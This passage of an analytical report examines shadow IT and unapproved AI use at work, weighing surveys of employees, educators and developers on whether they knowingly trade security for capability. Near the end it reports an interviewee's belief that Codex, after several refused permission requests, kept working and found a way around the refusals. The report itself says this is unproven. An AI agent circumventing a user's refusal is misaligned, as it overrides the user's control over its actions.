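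Critics doubt that people can do the calculation. Redmiles and colleagues summarise work in which Alessandro Acquisti and others found evidence of bounded rationality, meaning that people take only some of the relevant risks and benefits into account. The developer would have to guess who might see her code, what they could do with it and how much that would hurt her. If she leaves most of this out, her choice is weak evidence of how much she values privacy. The reasoning can also become circular, because a researcher who assumes that people share only when it benefits them can read every disclosure as proof that it did.

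A defender of the theory can reply that people do weigh privacy when they have clear information about it. In an online shopping experiment by Tsai and colleagues, also described by Redmiles and colleagues, participants who saw clear privacy information were more likely to buy from the site that protected their privacy, even at a higher price. This supports a limited version of the theory, in which people make real trade-offs if the choice is presented clearly. That version is less useful for AI agents, because nobody can reliably tell the developer how likely a hijack is, whereas a shop can summarise its privacy policy in a label. The calculus also leaves out other people, such as customers who lose privacy when the developer uploads their letters to get a better answer.

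### Predictions that evidence can test

The theories differ most clearly in what should happen when one part of the user's situation changes.

| Theory | Users learn more about the risk | Users face fewer prompts | Users bear more of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational rejection of advice | They take more care only if their own expected loss is larger than they thought | They follow more of the remaining prompts, if these are worth the effort | They accept more protection |
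| Compliance budget | Little changes unless protection also becomes less work | They have more patience for the remaining prompts and for other security tasks | They make more effort, but still look for workarounds when the load is too heavy |
| Hidden quality | They switch to safer products and pay more for them | Their choice of product does not become any safer | They look for guarantees and trusted brands, but still cannot identify the safer product |
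| Privacy calculus | Those who value privacy share less | Little changes | They share less |

Experiments can test the predictions about information most directly, for instance by telling some people the chance of a leak and not telling others. Participants have to believe the stated odds, and even vendors disagree about the odds for real agents.

Usage records can show whether people who see fewer prompts examine them more carefully. Anthropic's paid testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, which fits both an exhausted budget and habituation. Comparing products is also difficult because an agent that asks less often may ask only about its riskiest actions, so a higher refusal rate would not prove that users were paying more attention.

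Liability is the hardest to test, because researchers can rarely make employees pay for a real breach. The bank experiment is a small-scale substitute. Participants who started with $5 and could lose it had about 2.3 times the odds of turning on the protection as those who started with $1 and had to earn the rest. This suggests that people take more care of money they already have, but it does not show what happens when a loss moves from an employer to an employee. Moving losses can also backfire. The British banks grew careless when their customers bore the losses, although the customers could do little to prevent them and the banks could have prevented more.

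## Evidence from shadow IT, personal devices and cloud computing

Employees brought unapproved software, phones and online storage to work long before AI agents existed. Like the insurance developer, they had to weigh a useful tool against a risk that fell mostly on their employer or its customers. They usually chose these tools themselves, but the organisation usually decides whether to move its systems to the cloud, which means renting computers and software that an outside provider runs over the internet.

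### Benefits and excuses

Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Nonmalicious Security Violations in the Workplace*, surveyed people who use computers at work about deliberate rule-breaking not meant to do harm. Respondents were more willing to break a rule if they thought it would help them do their job, and less willing if they saw a security risk in it. The norms of their workgroup also mattered, but the punishment they expected had no significant effect.

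Perceived usefulness was associated with a stronger intention to break a rule and perceived risk with a weaker one, but the survey does not show that usefulness usually outweighs risk. It measured the strength of these associations, not how much risk a person would accept for a given gain. It also recorded intentions rather than actions, and people who already break a rule might overstate the benefits to justify themselves.

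Researchers call such self-justification neutralisation. *Insights into Understanding Employees' Compliance with IT Security Policies* takes the idea from Sykes and Matza, who asked in 1957 why people who are committed to a rule still break it. Silic, Barlow and Back (2017), in *A new perspective on neutralization and deterrence*, surveyed employees of four organisations about their intended and actual use of unapproved tools. One excuse, the "metaphor of the ledger", predicted both. People who use it treat past good conduct as credit that offsets a violation. The developer might feel that months of late nights have earned her the right to use the agent her colleague recommended.

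Someone who needs this excuse must know that a rule exists, but may know little about the danger it is meant to prevent. People may also come up with the excuse only after breaking the rule. The result is therefore better evidence that employees break rules deliberately than that they have weighed a security risk.

Haag, in *The Acceptance of Justifications among Shadow IT Users and Nonusers*, found that existing users' acceptance of excuses for using unapproved tools depended on whether they thought other people broke the rules too. Non-users accepted a colleague's excuse if they expected the tool to bring benefits. Usefulness may therefore matter more when people first consider a tool than when they continue using it, although comparing users with non-users cannot show how anyone's reasons changed over time.

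Unapproved systems can have real benefits. In a laboratory experiment, Haag, Eckhardt and Bozoyan (2015), in *Are Shadow System Users the Better IS Users?*, compared people who used unapproved systems with people who did not. Those who used them performed significantly better, both in their results and in how they carried out the task. But they were also more motivated by the work itself, so they might have done better with the official system too. Assigning the unapproved system at random would separate the effect of the tool from that of the person.

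### What employees know about the risk

Employees who work around security measures often know that it is unsafe. All 118 people whom Kirlappos and colleagues interviewed for their study of "shadow security" understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. In most of the workarounds the researchers describe, the employee knew the method was insecure but gave a reason for using it. One employee used an unencrypted memory stick to copy files and then deleted them from the stick, because this was quicker and easier than following the policy.

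That employee knew of the risk but said he did not have an encrypted stick. Other employees had no approved option at all. Thirteen described people using colleagues' accounts because official access took too long to arrange. One new team member got his own access about four months later, when he was about to leave. Of the 118 interviewees, 47 said security rules slowed their main work and 53 said security measures blocked it. Breaking a rule to save time may be a matter of convenience, but an employee whose work is blocked may have no safer way to do it.

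These counts come from volunteers at one company, who responded to a newsletter and received the equivalent of $40. The interviewers did not ask directly about violations, and the company's head of information security had encouraged people to take part, so some interviewees may not have mentioned their worst violations.

van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, found a similar gap between awareness and action at a large Dutch professional services firm. They collected 450 survey responses and then interviewed 32 employees. Of those interviewed, 23 named data leaks as a risk of unapproved tools and 14 named malware. The most common reason for using such tools was that the approved ones lacked a particular function, which 10 people mentioned. Another 8 mentioned habit, and 4 said that a client required the tool.

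Of the 32 interviewees, 17 were unfamiliar with the firm's policy, and more knew about the danger than about the policy. Two realised during the interview that their own behaviour might conflict with the policy. People who first notice such a conflict in an interview did not knowingly accept it when they chose the tool, even if they could already have listed the dangers.

Van Acken and colleagues sorted the attitudes they heard into four cautious "mindsets" and six risk-taking ones. They found cautious attitudes in 23 interviewees and risk-taking attitudes in 22, so at least 13 people expressed both. A single survey question about attitudes to risk would therefore miss much of this variation. For example, a consultant might refuse to put a client's accounts into an online tool but happily install a free program to convert a document. The sample is limited because the researchers recruited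 nobody from the IT department and most of the firm's staff had university degrees.

Some of these employees could have tried the safer route of submitting a tool to the firm for checks and possible approval, but staff seldom did. One consultant described asking the IT department as "a negotiation you need to win", because a refusal could leave him unable to do the client's work. A worker in that position may prefer not to ask, and so never learn whether the tool would have passed.

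### Teachers who keep apps they distrust

*Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions* (Kelso, Soneji and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 375 American educators in late 2024, all of whom had used technology their institution had not provided. The educators named 494 different apps, most often the quiz app Kahoot!, and 55 of them named ChatGPT. Only 24 mentioned security or privacy when explaining why they chose their apps, but when asked about it directly, 176 said they had considered it for at least one app.

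Sixty-two educators, or 17%, distrusted at least one app and kept using it. They said they had no suitable alternative or that the app had become part of their routine. Those without an alternative do not meet the second condition for a knowing trade. Those who depend on an app might have a safer option but would have to rebuild their lessons to use it. They are avoiding that work and may gain no extra capability by keeping the app.

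It is unclear how many educators had a usable alternative. Kelso and colleagues write that 117 chose unapproved apps even when institutional ones were available. But their table of reasons divides the same 117 into 84 cases of "lack institutional tools" and 33 of long-term use. If those 84 people had no institutional tool, or had one too outdated to use, then most of the 117 had no usable institutional alternative.

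In the same survey, 167 educators said they had uninstalled at least one app over privacy concerns, most commonly because it asked for unusual permissions. That is far more than the 62 who kept using an app they distrusted, although one person could belong to both groups. Deleting an app is easy when there are many alternatives, and the survey did not measure how useful the abandoned apps were, so it cannot show how much capability people would sacrifice for privacy.

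Students bore much of the risk. Ten of the 62 educators who distrusted an app also had students register with it, and three of those ten assumed that it did not comply with FERPA, the US law on student records. But educators showed some concern for other people's losses, and a user with such concern will accept more protection than her own share of the loss would suggest. Those who considered privacy when choosing apps scored higher on a measure of concern for other people's privacy, though the difference was small (4.71 on average, against 4.54 for the rest) and nearly everyone described themselves as concerned.

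These are self-reports, and some look unreliable. Three educators listed Edmodo, an online classroom service whose company had shut down in 2022, and only one said they had stopped using it.

### Rules, warnings and penalties

Fewer than a third of the educators, about 110, knew of any institutional policy on unapproved technology, and 22 of those admitted to breaking it. One of the 22 complained that the school had no workable way to adopt new technologies, "so [I] have to go against it".

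Kelso and colleagues surveyed people who all used unapproved technology, but only 22 admitted to breaking a policy. Much of that use was not forbidden. Of the 21 administrators they also surveyed, only three said that their institution clearly banned such tools. Thirteen said that it decided case by case, and seven had themselves recommended unapproved tools to teachers. A count of unapproved tools can therefore greatly overstate how many people are defying their employer.

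Ignorance of the risks may still explain much of the use of unapproved software. *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (2025) describes earlier research in companies that identified distrust of IT staff and a lack of security knowledge as reasons for such use. Both could apply at once, since an employee who distrusts the IT department is unlikely to ask it which programs are dangerous.

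Of the 107 educators whose institutions had warned them about the risks of unapproved tools, 33 said they had responded by dropping an app, switching to a safer one, turning on two-factor authentication or sharing less data. The other 74 may have judged the risk worth taking, ignored the warning or already been using their apps safely. The researchers had no comparable group that received no warning, so they could not tell how many of the 33 would have changed anyway.

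The evidence on punishment is weaker still. Guo and colleagues found that expected punishment made little difference to people's intentions, but that may be because those people did not expect anyone to enforce the rules. One administrator in the survey by Kelso and colleagues said that policies were "regularly ignored and rarely enforced". An employee who has almost no chance of receiving a severe penalty has little reason to change her plans, and her choice doesn't show what she would do if detection were likely.

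Managers can also punish rule-breaking informally. In an experiment in *Shadow IT Use, Outcome Effects, and Subjective Performance Evaluation* (Wood, 2017), participants decided whether to give an employee a bonus. They were less likely to award it if the employee had used an unapproved system, whether the results were good or poor. Employees who expect this have a reason to hide the tool and show only the results. They may then benefit from the tool without giving their employer a chance to make it safer.

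### Personal devices and accounts

Employees who use their own phones or laptops for work can move their employer's data to devices the employer does not control. In the survey by Kelso and colleagues, 83% of educators used personal devices for teaching. More than half of the whole sample, 231 people, had downloaded institutional documents such as grade books or student records to these devices. Of those 231, 127 had devices that backed up automatically to a personal cloud account.

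This survey measured reported behaviour, which is closer to an actual choice than an intention to follow a policy is. But an automatic backup does not require a decision each time. A teacher who turned it on years ago to save family photographs may not have realised that it now also copies her students' grades. If so, she created a security risk without deciding to trade security for capability.

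The Dutch employees reported much less use of personal equipment. About 76% said they did not use private devices or private email for work. Their employer managed their laptops and phones and blocked phones without its management software from accessing its systems. The contrast fits the idea that people use their own devices when their employer does not supply good ones. The samples could also explain it, since every educator in the American survey had used unapproved technology, while the Dutch survey was open to staff who had not.

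Neither research team observed what people did on their devices. Even the Dutch firm's own monitoring could detect only that someone had used a program, not whether they had used it for work or privately.

Blocking a tool on a work computer can push the work onto a less protected device. One Dutch interviewee said that if a website is blocked and an employee needs it, "you grab your phone, where it is not blocked". If the insurance company blocked coding agents on its laptops, the developer might copy the billing program to her home computer and run an agent there, and the block would still look successful in the company's logs.

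Personal accounts can defeat a protection in the same way. An administrator told Kelso and colleagues that academic staff routinely forwarded their work email to private addresses, where the institution's phishing controls could no longer detect attacks or stolen accounts. The staff may have only wanted a single inbox, and could bypass the controls without knowing about them.

Some of the Dutch consultants deliberately shifted the risk to their clients. Of the 21 interviewees who worked directly with clients, seven used laptops the clients provided. One explained that this made the client responsible for updates and put "the risk of these applications in their shoes". Van Acken and colleagues class this as a cautious attitude, and it protects the consultants' employer. It reduces the total risk only if the client can defend the laptop better. But the client has agreed to the arrangement and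 can refuse it, unlike customers whose records an employee leaks.

### Cloud services and the organisation's choice

An organisation buying a cloud service can bargain for protections that an employee cannot get alone. Kelso and colleagues report that American schools and universities usually evaluate the vendor, negotiate a contract and check that the service complies with the law. The versions they buy usually have stronger security than free or personal ones, and the contract may bar the vendor from using customer data to develop its products. Many institutions officially buy Canvas, a platform for running courses, but 33 of the educators in the survey used it without approval. Those educators may have had much the same features as official users, but they had no institutional contract to enforce.

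Employees sometimes choose an unapproved cloud service over an approved one that does much the same thing. Staff at the Dutch firm often reported using Google Drive, Dropbox and WeTransfer, although the firm had its own well-supported storage. Van Acken and colleagues suggest that staff brought the habit from their private lives. For storing a file, these services differ little from the firm's own, so capability is a weak explanation unless a client insists on one of them.

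When the organisation decides, it bears more of any loss than an individual employee would and has the means to investigate the risk, so its decision is more likely to be a considered trade. But if more firms adopt the cloud every year while the number reporting worries about its security stays the same, they are not necessarily accepting the danger that once kept them away.

Suppose the insurer is deciding whether to move its customer records to the cloud. It compares the yearly breach losses it expects on its own servers and in the cloud, and moves the records if the benefit exceeds the extra loss. The figures below are invented.

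| Situation | Expected loss, own servers | Expected loss, cloud | Benefit of moving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $50,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 | Stays |
| The cloud becomes more useful | $50,000 | $90,000 | $45,000 | Moves |
| The provider improves its security | $50,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | Moves |
| The insurer's own servers become harder to defend | $95,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 | Moves |

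If the insurer moves because the cloud has become more useful, it accepts the extra $40,000 risk that it first refused. If it moves because the provider has improved its security, it still trades some security for usefulness, but the extra risk is a quarter of what it was. If it moves because its own servers have become harder to defend, the cloud is now the safer option and there is no trade. The head of security could truthfully report being worried about the cloud in all three cases, because each involves an expected loss of at least $60,000 a year.

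Totals for a whole economy are even less informative, because they don't show whether the firms that use the cloud are the same firms that worry about its security. If 50% of firms use the cloud and 40% say that security concerns hold them back, the two groups could be separate. Some overlap is certain only when the two percentages add up to more than 100. Even firms in both groups may have moved their public website to the cloud and kept customer records on their own servers, which would be a sensible response to the risk.

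To show that firms had accepted a constant risk, researchers would have to follow the same firms over time and record which data they moved to the cloud, how well the provider protected it, and how risky it would have been not to move it. A yearly survey that records only whether a firm uses the cloud and whether it is concerned about security cannot distinguish between the rows of the table.

Organisations can officially adopt a tool that employees already use without approval. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites research that followed 27 unapproved systems after their discovery. Organisations phased out some, replaced others and kept the rest under the management of either the IT department or a business unit. Official adoption may make a tool much safer even if total use hardly changes.

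### What carries over to AI

The reasons employees gave for using unapproved software could apply equally to AI. The insurance developer's approved assistant lacks a function she needs, she may dread asking the IT department for another tool, and her colleague already uses one. The research also suggests that many users will know something about the danger, that warnings will change some of their behaviour, and that counts of unapproved tools will include a lot of use that no one has forbidden.

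It is harder to judge what users know about the risks they take with an agent, because an agent acts on its own. An employee who copies files to a memory stick she knows is unencrypted has chosen which files to put at risk. To understand her own risk, a developer who gives an agent her password has to foresee what the agent might do with it, including actions she would never have taken herself.

Canale and Soulis argue that agents also leave behind scripts and automated jobs that nobody has approved, some of which use AI and can create further tools. In their model, shadow IT grows exponentially if such tools multiply faster than the organisation retires them.

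In an invented example, a company has 100 unapproved tools and removes 10% of them each month. If employees add 20 a month by hand, the total levels off at 200, when removals match additions. If instead every ten tools generate two more each month, the total grows by 10% a month, reaches about 314 after a year and keeps growing. Canale and Soulis present their model as an argument and do not estimate how fast real agents create such tools. Much of what agents leave behind may also be harmless, such as a script that renames files once and never runs again.

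Agents may be harder to count than older unapproved software. A script of a few dozen lines can act as an agent, with no installer for a company's inventory to record. A simple monitoring rule can also confuse an agent that contacts a service and runs commands with an ordinary program that does both. Canale and Soulis tested this with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads on a single computer. Two rules that considered only behaviour wrongly flagged every ordinary program designed to resemble an agent. The researchers' own detector, which also identifies the service a program contacts, flagged none of these programs and found every agent in most runs. But when an agent ran only intermittently, the detector caught it in about one scan in three. Usage records could therefore miss people who use agents only occasionally.

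AI tools also change faster than the older technologies did. The employee who waited four months for access to a company system probably found it much the same, but an AI tool that takes four months to approve may by then be well behind the newest one. The gap between approved and unapproved tools can therefore reopen soon after an employer closes it. Tools can also gain new abilities. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 tools for agents, in which tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. A security check of a read-only tool would not cover a later version that can send messages or delete files.

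AI models' resistance to attack also changes, so statistics on AI use call for the same caution as cloud statistics. If use of agents doubles in a year while concern about security stays the same, users may have accepted more risk, but they may also have moved to safer models or given agents less sensitive work.

Approved and unapproved AI tools can run the same model. Canale and Soulis note that most agents let the user switch between different ways of reaching a model by changing a single setting. A developer who switches from the company's account to her own and changes nothing else loses the company's protections without getting a more capable model. She is more likely to have switched because of a usage limit, a wish for secrecy or a forgotten setting than because she wanted better answers.

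If an employee's personal account gives her the same model as the company's but lets it run commands or work overnight, she gains capability, but the gain comes from the access she has granted. If researchers ask only whether employees prefer their own AI tools to the company's, they cannot distinguish this gain from other reasons for preferring a personal tool. To do that, they would have to record the model, account and permissions for each use, and ask the employee what she could not do with the approved version.

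## What employees, developers and organisations say

Most surveys of AI at work record whether employees use unapproved tools, but few record what those tools can do that approved ones cannot, or how much employees know about the security risks.

The largest study is a 2025 one by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. Canale and Soulis cite it along with a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn. BlackFog (2026), which sells software against data theft, commissioned its own survey. TrustedTech's *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security* also reports a survey that the company, a Microsoft reseller, commissioned. Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds* gives results from 1Password, which makes password software. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* covers a survey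 by the computer maker Lenovo, and Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* covers one by Cybernews, a security news site. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in Fortune on a study by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

| Who asked | Whom and when | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | 48,000 people worldwide, 2025 | Using AI in ways that break the employer's policies | 44% of employees |
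| Microsoft and LinkedIn | 31,000 people, 2024 | Bringing their own AI tools to work | 78% of those who use AI |
| BlackFog (**security vendor**) | 2,000 UK and US staff of companies with more than 500 employees, November 2025 | Using AI tools the employer has not sanctioned | 49% |
| 1Password (**security vendor**) | 5,200 knowledge workers, 2025 | Using unapproved AI tools | 27% |
| Lenovo (sells computers and IT services) | 6,000 full-time staff of organisations with at least 1,000 workers, 12 countries, December 2025 and January 2026 | Using AI outside the IT department's oversight | Between a fifth and a third |
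| TrustedTech (sells Microsoft software) | 2,001 UK and US employees, March 2026 | Using unapproved AI tools | 48% |
| Cybernews (security news site) | More than 1,000 US employees | Using AI tools the company has not formally approved | 59% |
| MIT's Project NANDA | Companies, 2025 | Workers' use of personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks | Workers at more than 90% of companies |

The published summaries paraphrase the questions, so the third column does too. Without the exact wording, some of the percentages are hard to interpret. For example, an employee who tried an unapproved chatbot once and another who uses it every day might both have answered yes.

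### Why the estimates differ

MIT's figure is the highest because it counts companies, including those where few workers use a personal account. If 5% of workers used one, independently of one another, a company with 50 staff would have a 92% chance of employing at least one such worker.

In Microsoft and LinkedIn's survey, 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI at work. Of those users, 78% brought their own AI tools, or about 59% of all knowledge workers.

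The surveys also define the behaviour differently. Using an unapproved tool does not always break a rule, and employees can also break rules while using approved tools. In 1Password's survey, 27% had used unapproved AI tools and 37% did not always follow their company's AI policy, so at least 10% must have broken the policy in some other way, perhaps by pasting customer records into an approved assistant.

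In the Cybernews survey, 59% of employees used unapproved AI, but only 10% said their employer strictly prohibited it, and 16% said their employer actively encouraged it. At least 49% of employees therefore used unapproved AI without breaking a strict ban. In TrustedTech's survey, reported in Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*, 14% of employees used AI tools without knowing whether their employer had approved them.

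TrustedTech's 48% figure for unapproved use depends heavily on whom it surveyed. The rate was 65% among decision-makers and 31% among staff below them. The simple average of the two is 48%, which suggests that decision-makers made up about half the sample. In a company where one employee in five is a decision-maker, the same rates would give about 38% overall.

IT departments are not a reliable check on these estimates. TechTarget's *AI at the Endpoint* (2025), which Intel distributes, compared IT teams' perceptions with employees' reported use and found that shadow AI was widespread but perhaps less common than IT managers expected. Canale and Soulis, however, cite a review of 107 studies of older shadow IT that found IT chiefs vastly underestimate it.

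In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI. If some of them also hid it from researchers, the true figures are higher than the published ones.

### What the sponsors stand to gain

BlackFog and 1Password can sell more security software to companies that worry about shadow AI. TrustedTech and Lenovo sell products that could replace unapproved tools, and KPMG advises companies on AI. BlackFog and TrustedTech hired polling firms (Sapio Research and Censuswide, respectively) to run their surveys, but a sponsor can still influence the questions and choose which answers to publicise.

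A survey whose sponsor has an interest in the result does not necessarily report a higher figure. 1Password's 27% is one of the lowest in the table and well below the 44% in the study that a university helped to run, though the two studies used different questions.

The choice of questions may matter more, because people will look more reckless in a survey that covers only the risks they take than in one that also covers the risks they avoid. BlackFog's announcement gives the share of employees who think unapproved tools are worth the security risks, but not the share who have given up a tool because of those risks. Kelso and colleagues found that far more educators had uninstalled an app over privacy concerns than were still using one they distrusted.

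Survey figures can also change as other outlets repeat them. TechRadar's *Is 'Shadow AI' a threat to your business?* reported that 58% of employees in BlackFog's survey used unapproved or free AI tools instead of the company's own. According to BlackFog's announcement, 49% used unsanctioned tools, and 58% of that group relied on free versions, which is about 28% of everyone surveyed.

Canale and Soulis cite an IBM study in which breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations where shadow AI was widespread. Journal of Accountancy describes the same figure as the extra cost of a breach caused by shadow AI. But organisations with a lot of shadow AI may also have weaker security in general, so the comparison does not show that the unapproved tools caused the extra cost.

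### Questions about accepting the risk

BlackFog's survey asked most directly about knowingly trading away security. Of its respondents, 60% agreed that the security risks of unsanctioned AI tools are worth taking to work faster or meet deadlines. Only 49% said they used such tools, so at least 11% held this opinion without acting on it. The share who both held it and used the tools could be between 9% and 49%.

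The survey statement is easy to agree with because it names a specific benefit, meeting a deadline, but no specific harm. Someone who imagines a reprimand from the IT department can agree as readily as someone who imagines the theft of a customer file. People also tend to agree with survey statements, whatever the subject.

The insurance developer's answer might depend on how the same decision is described to her. She might well agree that an unapproved agent is worth the risk if it gets the billing program moved on time, but she might disagree that she should expose customers' bank details to finish a day early.

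When BlackFog compared senior and junior staff, it rephrased the result as a belief that "speed trumps privacy or security". A person who would accept a security risk to meet one deadline does not necessarily believe that, and the statement behind the 60% did not mention privacy.

The Reddit users whom Li and colleagues studied brought up trading privacy for usefulness without being asked. This suggests that the idea of a trade did not come from survey questions, though people who discuss chatbots on Reddit may not resemble employees in general.

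TrustedTech's results are more informative about whether people who use unapproved AI know that it carries risks. Lagonsin (2026), in *It & telecoms workers most likely to use shadow AI*, reports that 73% of IT and telecoms workers used unapproved AI and 84% recognised the security or privacy risks. Those figures add up to 157%, so at least 57% of the sector's respondents did both. More than three-quarters of the sector's users of unapproved AI therefore knew of some risk. By the same calculation, at least 39% of all respondents in finance and 14% in education did both.

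This suggests that ignorance of the risks alone does not explain the use of unapproved AI in IT and telecoms. Awareness varied much less between sectors than behaviour did. In education, 76% recognised the risks and 38% used unapproved AI. The reported benefits differed more, with 52% of IT and telecoms workers saying that AI saved them at least five hours a week, compared with 19% in education. A larger benefit may lead people to accept the risk, although people who use AI more also have more opportunities to save time.

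Julian Hamood, TrustedTech's founder, concluded that shadow AI is a problem of provision and policy rather than ignorance, though his company sells the kind of provision he recommends. In the same survey, 58% of IT and telecoms workers said they did not get enough training to use AI safely, and 57% said their organisation lacked clear guidance. Many of them may know that unapproved AI is risky in general but not what their own tool could leak, so they would not meet the first condition for a knowing trade, which requires fairly specific knowledge. The sector figures are less precise than the overall ones because the 2,001 respondents were spread across at least ten sectors, with an average of no more than about 200 in each.

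### Whether employees had a safer option

Many survey answers concern people who have no approved tool. In BlackFog's survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company provided no approved option. In Lenovo's survey, 22% of AI users said their employer provided no AI tools for work. People without an approved tool do not meet the second condition, even if they know about the danger.

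An approved tool may do too little. In the Cybernews survey, 52% said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. An employee whose approved tool does only part of the job can knowingly trade security for capability by turning to a stronger one. The survey does not show how many dissatisfied employees lacked a capability and how many just found the approved tool awkward to use.

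TrustedTech asked people whether they would keep using AI tools if their workplace banned the tools and they faced disciplinary action. Among decision-makers, 37% said yes, compared with 19% of the staff below them. Under a complete ban, employees have no approved AI to fall back on, and the risk in the question is to their jobs rather than their employer's data. The answers therefore indicate how much people value having any AI, not how much security they would give up for more capable AI.

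For *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals in 2024 and early 2025. Eight had employers that prohibited generative AI, and five of those eight said they had used it secretly.

AI often gave the interviewees access to the work itself. Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that reads text aloud but cannot scan a page at a glance. One interviewee said that checking a thousand lines of code, character by character, could take a whole day. ChatGPT identified missing parentheses on line 998 for him. Other interviewees used AI to interpret diagrams or describe screenshots that colleagues had sent without a text version.

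Instead of using AI, the visually impaired interviewees could ask a sighted colleague, write their own software or do the task slowly, but these options had drawbacks. Several worried that repeated requests for help would make colleagues think less of them. One had lost projects after disclosing his visual impairment, and AI helped him avoid disclosing it. Approved tools were not always accessible either. One employer had built its own version of ChatGPT for staff, but an interviewee could not use it with his impairment.

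The secret users clearly meet the third condition, because AI let them do work they otherwise could not do, or could do only with help. They meet the second only in part. It is harder to say whether they meet the first, because the dangers they described were mostly getting caught and relying on wrong answers. They found wrong answers harder to spot than sighted colleagues did. Three interviewees used AI on personal laptops instead of their corporate devices. This protected them from detection, but any employer code they pasted in would then be on machines the employer did not control.

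Some interviewees followed the rules. One found it hard to resist using AI until their employer allowed selected models. Cha and colleagues recommend that employers buy accessible tools and treat AI as a workplace accommodation for employees who need it. That would remove the reason for secrecy, whereas another security warning would leave employees still needing help to read diagrams.

### Why managers report more unapproved use

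In all three surveys that compare managers with their staff, managers admit to more unapproved use or more willingness to accept the risk. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of presidents and top executives put speed before privacy or security, against 37% of administrative staff. In TrustedTech's survey, 73% of top executives said they used unapproved AI, as did 93% of executives and senior managers in the Cybernews survey.

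Moral hazard alone would not predict this, because a chief executive who owns shares in the company probably bears more of a loss than a clerk does and should be more careful, other things being equal. But she may gain more from the tool, or think harm less likely. She may also have the authority to accept the risk for the company. If she can approve tools herself, her chatbot may be "unapproved" only because she skipped the paperwork.

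The reasons decision-makers gave TrustedTech for using unapproved tools only partly support the idea that users trade security for capability. The most common was limited access to approved tools (29%), and 28% found the unapproved tools more efficient. Three other reasons concerned secrecy: 24% worried that their organisation would see how often they used AI and that this could affect their career, 23% thought heavier use might raise doubts about their abilities, and 23% did not want their manager to monitor them.

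KPMG writes that employees turn to shadow AI because it is faster, easier and less restrictive than official tools. An employee who wants an easier tool may only want convenience, while one who wants fewer restrictions may want a capability that the employer has disabled for security reasons.

TrustedTech also presents its senior respondents as people who know the danger and go ahead anyway. It found that 56% of decision-makers were worried about shadow AI in their organisation and 65% used it. At least 21% must have done both, or about a third of the users. The other worried managers might not have used it themselves and might have been worried about their colleagues' use.

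### What developers say they would allow

The study by Salerno and colleagues is more useful for judging users' decisions, because its participants were software practitioners who answered questions about particular kinds of access, and no security vendor ran it. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 48% reported reading requests carefully, 34% skimming them, and 21% approving them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

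The wording of the question also affected the answers. When asked about their attention in general, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, while 48% said they read the requests carefully. Some of them may check only the part they think is important. About a third looked at which file the request named, and a quarter looked at the command or title.

Users distinguished sharply between kinds of access:

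| Kind of access or request | Response |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | 98% more likely to grant |
| Access in a controlled or isolated environment | 82% more likely to grant |
| Access with clearly limited scope | 81% more likely to grant |
| Deleting files | 69% less likely to grant, 23% would never grant |
| Requests that do not fit the task | 67% less likely to grant |
| Email or other personal information | 59% would never grant |
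| Root or "sudo" access (full control of the computer) | 56% would never grant |

These answers suggest that developers consider risk as well as whether a tool gets the work done. But their limits can conflict in practice. If the insurance developer gives an agent read-only access to a project folder containing a password file, she grants both the most acceptable kind of access and one of the least acceptable. The 62% who would never grant access to sensitive data might grant it this way without noticing.

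Approving by default is not always a risk either. Three of the 18 interviewees paid less attention to requests when the agent worked in a controlled environment, and relied on the sandbox to limit the damage. The sandbox made it safer for them to give the agent more freedom. Counting only careless approvals in a survey would wrongly class them as having given up security.

Two other interviewees came closer to knowingly trading security for capability. One described having three hours to deliver something, and testing and shipping the agent's work without reading any of it. This person trusted the tool but doubted that it always did what it claimed, and wondered which files it might open. The other sometimes turned off permission checks, let the agent run and hoped that it would do the right thing. Both knew that something could go wrong and could have reviewed more of the agent's work. They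 took the risk to get more done with less supervision, which is part of capability. Their answers come nearest of any in these surveys and interviews to passing the three-part test, but neither person described a specific security weakness, and the first may have been thinking mainly about faulty code.

Refusing an agent's request may also protect users less than they expect. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but continued to work, and the interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals. An agent can continue by a harmless route, so this does not prove it did anything it was not permitted to do. But users who cannot tell whether a refusal has worked have less reason to refuse.

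Many respondents wanted protections that would require less of their attention. A permanent record of the agent's activity appealed to 58%, and 56% wanted finer control over permissions or resources. One respondent wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid watching them constantly, an attempt to keep both security and capability.

The respondents were unpaid volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and more than half worked in Sweden or Brazil. They may have had stronger views on permissions than most developers. Their answers also describe what they believe they do, which may differ from what they do when a permission prompt appears.

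### What developers' falling concern means

Developers are using AI agents more and have become less likely to see security as an obstacle. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) compares the company's April survey of 1,100 people with its larger 2025 survey. Between the two, use of agents at work nearly doubled, while the share who strongly agreed that security concerns were a barrier to using them fell from 56% to 44%.

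This could mean that developers were accepting more risk, but other concerns fell as well. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier fell from 57% to 47%, and the share who saw cost as a barrier fell from 53% to 38%. A change specific to security would not explain all three declines. Agents may have improved, or the April survey may have attracted more enthusiasts. People who already use agents may also have stopped calling security a "barrier" even though they still worry about it.

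The totals are little help in judging whether worried developers use agents, because the 59% who used them and the 44% who strongly agreed that they were concerned about security could be almost entirely different people.

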